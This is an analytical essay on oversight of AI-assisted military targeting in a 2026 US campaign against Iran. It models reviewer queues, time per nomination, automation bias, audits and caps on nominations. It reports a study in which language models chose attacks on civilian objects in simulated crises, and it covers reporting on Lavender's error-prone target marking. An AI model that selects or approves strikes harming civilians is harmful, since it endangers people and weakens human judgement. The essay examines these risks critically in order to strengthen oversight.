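The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the war's first 24 hours with Maven's help, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. That was ten times what had been possible before Maven, but the pace did not last. The American total after four days was a little over 2,000, according to Airwars' *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026), so the next three days averaged about 330 targets a day. The Pentagon's sworn figure of 2,000 targets in 96 hours is consistent with that total.

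CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) put the number of targets at about 6,000 after 13 days. CENTCOM later reported more than 11,000 by 28 March, day 29, and more than 13,000 by 6 April, day 38. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, gives 13,000 for the one-month mark, about a week early. The mistake may come from a CENTCOM report, relayed in Kurdistan24's *CENTCOM* (2026), that listed 12,300 targets and 13,000 combat flights for the first month.

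Israel kept a separate count, which The Jerusalem Post reports as around 4,000 targets over 38 days, bringing the two countries' total to about 17,000. Those 4,000 targets contained about 6,700 components, because one target might be an entire base with several buildings, and the Israeli air force made 10,800 attacks on them. Airwars warns that targets, strikes and munitions are different things and that no standard ratio converts one into another. Aaj TV's *US and Israel sustain air campaign on Iran after three weeks* relays a CSIS estimate of more than 15,000 targets by day 14, over half of them attributed to Israel. That share alone exceeds Israel's final count of 4,000, so the estimate probably included attacks as well as targets.

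The unit of counting matters to analysts because a base with seven buildings may be one line on a target list, but someone has to check all seven, and one may be a school. The counts also leave out rejected nominations, so the staff must have examined more targets than they struck.

The next table applies the example's objection rate of about 4 per cent to several campaigns. The figures for campaigns outside Iran come from Airwars.

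| Campaign | Targets struck | Average per day | Objections per day at the example's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| US in Iran, first day | 1,000+ | 1,000 | 41 |
| US in Iran, 38 days | 13,000+ | 340 | 14 |
| Israel in Lebanon, first day of the September 2024 escalation | 1,600 | 1,600 | 66 |
| Israel in Gaza, 23 days from October 2023 | 11,000 | 480 | 20 |
| US in Yemen, 52 days in 2025 | 1,000+ | 20 | Fewer than 1 |
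| US-led coalition against Islamic State, first six months | 3,000+ | 17 | Fewer than 1 |

### The reviewers' queue

Suppose a reviewer needs 45 minutes on average to read the folder, look at the images, hear both sides and write a decision. Forty-one disputes then take about 31 hours of work a day, and two reviewers on duty day and night supply 48. They would be busy 64 per cent of the time. That sounds comfortable, but disputes do not arrive at convenient intervals. If *h* is the average handling time and *ρ* is the share of time the reviewers are busy, the average wait before one of them picks up a dispute is:

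*h* × *ρ*² / (1 − *ρ*²)

The average wait here would be 45 × 0.41 / 0.59, or about 31 minutes. A reviewer would be free immediately for roughly half of the disputes, and about one in five would wait more than an hour. Including the review itself, an analyst would have a decision after 76 minutes on average. That is quick for the walled compound, but the truck with the launcher would have left long before then.

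This is the standard result for a queue with two servers. It assumes that objections arrive at random, at the same average rate day and night, and that handling times follow an exponential distribution, with many short cases and a few very long ones. It also assumes that either reviewer can take any objection, in order of arrival, and that neither needs a break. The 45 minutes excludes any wait for a drone or satellite, since the reviewer can work on another case meanwhile.

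Some of these assumptions would not hold in a real headquarters. Staff tend to finish nominations in batches, just before the deadline for the next round of air tasking. If all 41 objections arrived together, the average wait would be over seven hours, and the last objection would wait 15 hours.

Some disputes will also run long. *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026) reports that in British targeting doctrine, the legal adviser considers whether the force could lawfully strike, and the policy adviser considers whether it should. An analyst who thinks a lawful strike would turn a whole district against the force is raising the policy adviser's question, which no new image will settle. If the average dispute took an hour instead of 45 minutes, the average wait would grow from 31 minutes to about two hours and 40 minutes.

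At 2,000 nominations a day, the same analysts would file about 82 objections. These would take 62 hours to review, but the two reviewers have only 48 hours available between them. The backlog would grow by about 18 objections a day, and within a week both reviewers would need two full days to clear it, even if no new objections arrived. Four reviewers would cut the average wait to about 11 minutes. This is shorter than the wait with two reviewers and half the load, because a larger team is more likely to have someone free.

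These figures assume that one person can decide a dispute. A three-member duty panel that hears every case together can handle no more cases than a single reviewer. It would have 24 hours a day to do 31 hours of work, so it would fall behind on the first day. Two panels would keep up, but filling their six seats around the clock takes 26 people on 40-hour weeks. It would take fewer people to let one member settle most disputes alone and bring in the other two for hard cases.

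The load also depends on how readily analysts object. If they objected to 10 per cent of sound nominations instead of 3 per cent, 1,000 nominations would produce 110 disputes and 83 hours of work.

### Fourteen minutes per nomination

Twenty analysts working 12-hour shifts have 240 hours between them, or 14.4 minutes for each of 1,000 nominations if they do nothing else. Writing 41 objections at 40 minutes apiece would reduce that to 12.8 minutes.

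The number 20 comes from the claim that a 20-person cell using Maven matched the work of the 2,000-person cell that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. CSIS traces the claim to exercises that the XVIII Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024. An exercise can show that 20 people keep pace, but there appears to be no public comparison of how many wrong targets each cell let through. Central Command surely had more than 20 people working on Iran, but it has not published how many, or how long they spent on each target.

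Whether 14.4 minutes is enough depends on what the software has already done. Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel and Project Maven's founding director, said that before such tools, staff spent about 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. At that ratio, an analyst with 14.4 minutes would have spent about 26 seconds on analysis. If Maven gathers the data, the analyst could spend nearly all of the time judging whether the tubes in the yard are irrigation pipe. CSIS similarly argues that the system can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour.

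The argument is good if staff numbers hold up. If we take Cukor's loose figures literally, each person can do 33 times as much analysis with the software. A staff of unchanged size could then handle ten times as many targets and still give each about three times as much analysis as before. But if 20 people replace 2,000 and the number of targets stays the same, each target gets only a third as much as before. If a command makes that staff cut and also handles ten times as many targets, each target gets about 2 seconds of analysis for every minute it used to get.

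### Twenty seconds

The best-known report of hurried review comes from Gaza. In April 2024, the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call reported, citing intelligence officers, that a system called Lavender had marked tens of thousands of Palestinians as suspected militants. Officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike, mainly to check that the person was male. They also said they knew the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases.

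The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. In December 2024 The Washington Post reported a debate inside the army over whether its software's recommendations had received enough scrutiny. That report is consistent with the officers' account but does not confirm the 20-second figure. Talbert (2026), in *The Triage Trap*, calls the Lavender reporting politically contested. The two numbers are still widely repeated, and in March 2026 Common Dreams quoted a journalist who stated them as fact.

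At 20 seconds each, one person could get through 1,000 nominations in under six hours, and a protected channel would receive very few objections. Suppose that at this speed analysts notice 10 per cent of the wrong nominations instead of 60 per cent, and object to 0.5 per cent of the sound ones. They would file about seven objections a day, two of them right. Reviewers would start on each one in under a minute on average, and no backlog would form. The channel would look excellent by every measure a headquarters is likely to track, but 18 of the 20 wrong nominations would go through instead of eight.

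The small number of objections might mean that the software had improved, and a commander could easily assume so. To find out, somebody has to check nominations that nobody disputed.

### Evidence on deferring to the machine

Time is only part of the problem, because people also change their minds when a machine disagrees with them. Colin Holbrook and colleagues at the University of California, Merced, tested this in two experiments published in 2024, with more than 500 participants. They saw a rapid series of images marked as enemies or civilians, then identified one from memory and decided whether to fire from a simulated drone. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, they usually reversed their decision, and their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50, no better than guessing.

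Expertise does not remove the tendency to over-rely on automated advice. In a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors with AI training diagnosed six written cases with a chatbot's advice available. Half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases, and they scored about 73 per cent on average, against 85 per cent for the others. A little knowledge of AI may even increase over-reliance. In a 2024 study, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn had 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft with advice from software or a human analyst. People with some knowledge of AI were more prone to over-rely on it than those with the most.

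None of these participants was a working target analyst, and nobody's life depended on the answers. But soldiers have made similar errors in combat. According to Talbert, Patriot missile crews in 2003 trusted their system's threat classifications over human observations that contradicted them, which contributed to two friendly aircraft being shot down. Apparently no one has published an experiment in which military analysts worked to a wartime quota and researchers counted how many planted errors they caught at different speeds. The drop from 60 per cent to 10 in the example is therefore a guess, but the Pentagon could measure it fairly cheaply.

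Talbert, an Army Reserve officer and data scientist, suggests some software changes that would add little time. The screen could hide the model's confidence score until the analyst has recorded a judgement. Questioning a target should also take no more effort than approving it, because people will approve by default if questioning takes five clicks and approving takes one. At 14 minutes per nomination, a slow form will deter objections. A one-click flag that lets the analyst explain within the hour would help, and a planned target could wait that long.

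He also describes an error that no such change would fix. Software may discard the competing explanations before anyone sees the nomination, so an analyst who receives "launcher store" never learns that "farm" was an alternative. In one training exercise, Talbert played on the enemy side, whose software lost track of a person leaving a hotel by a side exit because it had ranked that camera's footage too low. An analyst found the person by manually rewinding the video and recognising an uneven walk, which would take anyone more than 20 seconds.

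### Doing the checking before the war

Analysts could have done much of the first day's review before the war began. Spending 45 minutes on each of the first day's 1,000 targets, disputed or not, would take 750 hours. Ten analysts working eight-hour days could finish in under two weeks, and the administration had spent weeks planning the war. The channel would need extra people only during planning, when there is still time to borrow them from other commands.

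Over the whole campaign, a smaller share of the targets would qualify. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said in April that more than 4,000 of the 13,000 targets were dynamic, according to IANS's *13,000 strikes, 13 US troops killed in war with Iran* (2026). That leaves at most 9,000 planned targets, some of which the force developed during the war. A few of the dynamic targets might also have benefited from an early check, because some may have begun as planned targets. In a briefing transcript published by Iran Watch, Defense Secretary Hegseth described a dynamic target as one that changes while the aircraft is in the air.

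The main weakness of an early review is that it goes out of date. A building that was empty in January may shelter a family by the end of February. Software that compares satellite images could reopen a review when a site changes, so analysts could concentrate on the few dozen places that look different. Secrecy is a smaller problem. More people would see the list before a surprise attack, but they could examine targets without knowing whether or when an attack would come.

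After the first day, the same reviewers would have far less to do. At the campaign's average of 340 targets a day, the example produces 14 disputes, and two reviewers would start reviewing each one within a few minutes. They could use the spare hours to check undisputed nominations, which may deserve more suspicion as a war goes on because a force that runs short of good targets will be tempted to accept weaker ones. O'Connor writes that by July, Admiral Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the list of Iranian targets was mostly exhausted.

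### Sorting, sampling and objecting in bulk

When the queue is long, disputes in which civilians are most at risk could go first. If a quarter of the 41 disputes had priority, their average wait would fall from 31 minutes to about 13, and the others would wait about 37. This is an easy improvement, but it works only while a minority qualify. Airwars laid a US map of the strikes over a map of population density and found that the targets clustered in the most crowded parts of Iran. A rule that gave priority to every target near housing might therefore cover most of the list. Priority should probably depend on how many people are likely to be in the building at the planned hour.

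Objecting to a data source or a model saves far more time than disputing each nomination. In the earlier example, 60 nominations in farming districts relied on the same mistaken detection of launch tubes. Sixty separate disputes would take 45 reviewer-hours, while a thorough review of the detection might take one reviewer a day. Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to CSIS, and has since added more, so one faulty source could affect many targets. Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of military AI, points out that such systems feed the results of one algorithm into the next, and that each algorithm has its own flaws. An analyst who sees only the final nomination may not be able to tell which algorithm failed. An engineer or a data manager might be the best person to object, so the channel should be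 open to them too.

Random checks would show whether analysts raise few objections because there are few errors or because they are missing them. Suppose auditors fully examine 50 undisputed nominations a day. If analysts are attentive, about 0.8 per cent of those nominations are wrong, and the auditors would expect to find three errors in a week. If analysts spend only 20 seconds on each, about 1.8 per cent are wrong, and the auditors would expect to find six. It would take a week or two to see the difference, so sampling could not have revealed the problem in time for the war's opening strikes. At 45 minutes each, the audits would also add 38 hours of work a day, more than the disputes themselves.

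Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the answer afterwards. In his experience, civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody had challenged, and AI that copies existing tasks can speed up that kind of error.

### Software that objects

Summers argues that the technology that accelerates targeting should also improve oversight. Software could compare every nomination with public maps, look for newer images, and draft an objection for an analyst to correct, with no loss of performance from fatigue by nomination 800. Lewis says that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, and so don't get them, which suggests that purchasing is part of the obstacle.

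Having the software draft objections would save analysts more time than it saved reviewers. If it cut the time to write an objection from 40 minutes to five, analysts would save 24 hours a day in total, or about a minute and a half per nomination. But objections would become easier to file, and reviewers would still need 45 minutes for each. A program that objected to 10 per cent of sound nominations would need four reviewers instead of two, and people would soon learn to ignore it. It would be safer to start with a few checks that rarely raise false alarms, such as whether a public map shows a school within the damage radius.

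If a language model makes the judgement, the choice of model could matter a great deal. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) reports 90 simulated crises in which GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 or Llama 3.1 chose military actions. All three models attacked civilian objects in some simulations. Llama 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, almost four times Gemini 2.5's average of 0.90. The models also tolerated more civilian harm as a crisis went on. These models are now old, had no special preparation for military use, and were choosing strikes rather than checking them. Still, models may differ as much in how readily they notice a civilian site, and a command should test for that before relying on any of them.

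A screening program, like an outside reviewer, needs different evidence from that used to produce the nomination. Specialists would still have to decide, for example, whether the children on the map are at school that morning, although *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) presents AI as the replacement for most of Central Command's civilian-harm team.

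### A cap on nominations

The bluntest adaptation is to limit how many nominations a staff may pass in a day. If a command requires an analyst to spend 30 minutes on each one, 20 analysts on 12-hour shifts can handle 480. To pass 1,000, it would need 42 analysts.

A cap of 480 targets a day would have allowed the campaign's average of 340, though it would have delayed some strikes on busier days. It would have been most disruptive on the opening day, but targets that analysts had properly reviewed before the war could be exempt. With that exemption, the cap would mostly force commanders to choose between hiring analysts, starting reviews earlier and striking less. It would also quantify the shortage of targeting specialists, which is otherwise easy to ignore. But staff could meet the limit by merging several buildings into one nomination, so the cap should count buildings.

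The military objection to a cap is that an enemy would not observe it. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi crews fired Scud missiles from mobile launchers that could be miles away by the time American radar had located the firing point (Newcastle University, 2026). The Pentagon has worked since then to shorten the time between finding a target and striking it. Speed also protects American forces. In The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, Lieutenant Colonel Patricia Brennan cites the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, who credited AI with cutting the time to get threat intelligence into a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco see similar room to shorten the 72 hours it takes to plan a day's air missions. A shorter cycle would leave analysts less time to object, but the intelligence behind each strike would be more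 recent.

Critics question what this speed achieves. In interview remarks republished by the AI Now Institute, Khlaaf said it is "really a cover for indiscriminate targeting", given how inaccurate the models are. The public evidence does not show that the Iran strikes were indiscriminate. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, made a more careful criticism, telling O'Connor that leaders have confused the pace of strikes with victory. Nearly nine months after the first day's 1,000 targets, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region. At a congressional hearing in September, witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

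Much of the disagreement comes from using one word for both how fast a force handles one item and how many it handles in a day. Warning a pilot within three seconds, or finding a launcher with a drone before it moves, depends on the first. Reaching 1,000 targets depends on the second. Protecting pilots and catching launchers does not require approving hundreds of fixed buildings by the same evening. Surprise is a real reason to hit many fixed sites at once, but it lasts perhaps a day or two, and it applies to the targets that planners have had the longest time to check. Talbert, who accepts that "slow can be dead" against a strong opponent, would let machines run fast in missile defence and keep deliberate strikes slow enough for judgement. On his approach, a cap would exempt incoming missiles and launchers about to fire, but apply in full to fixed targets such as a walled compound.
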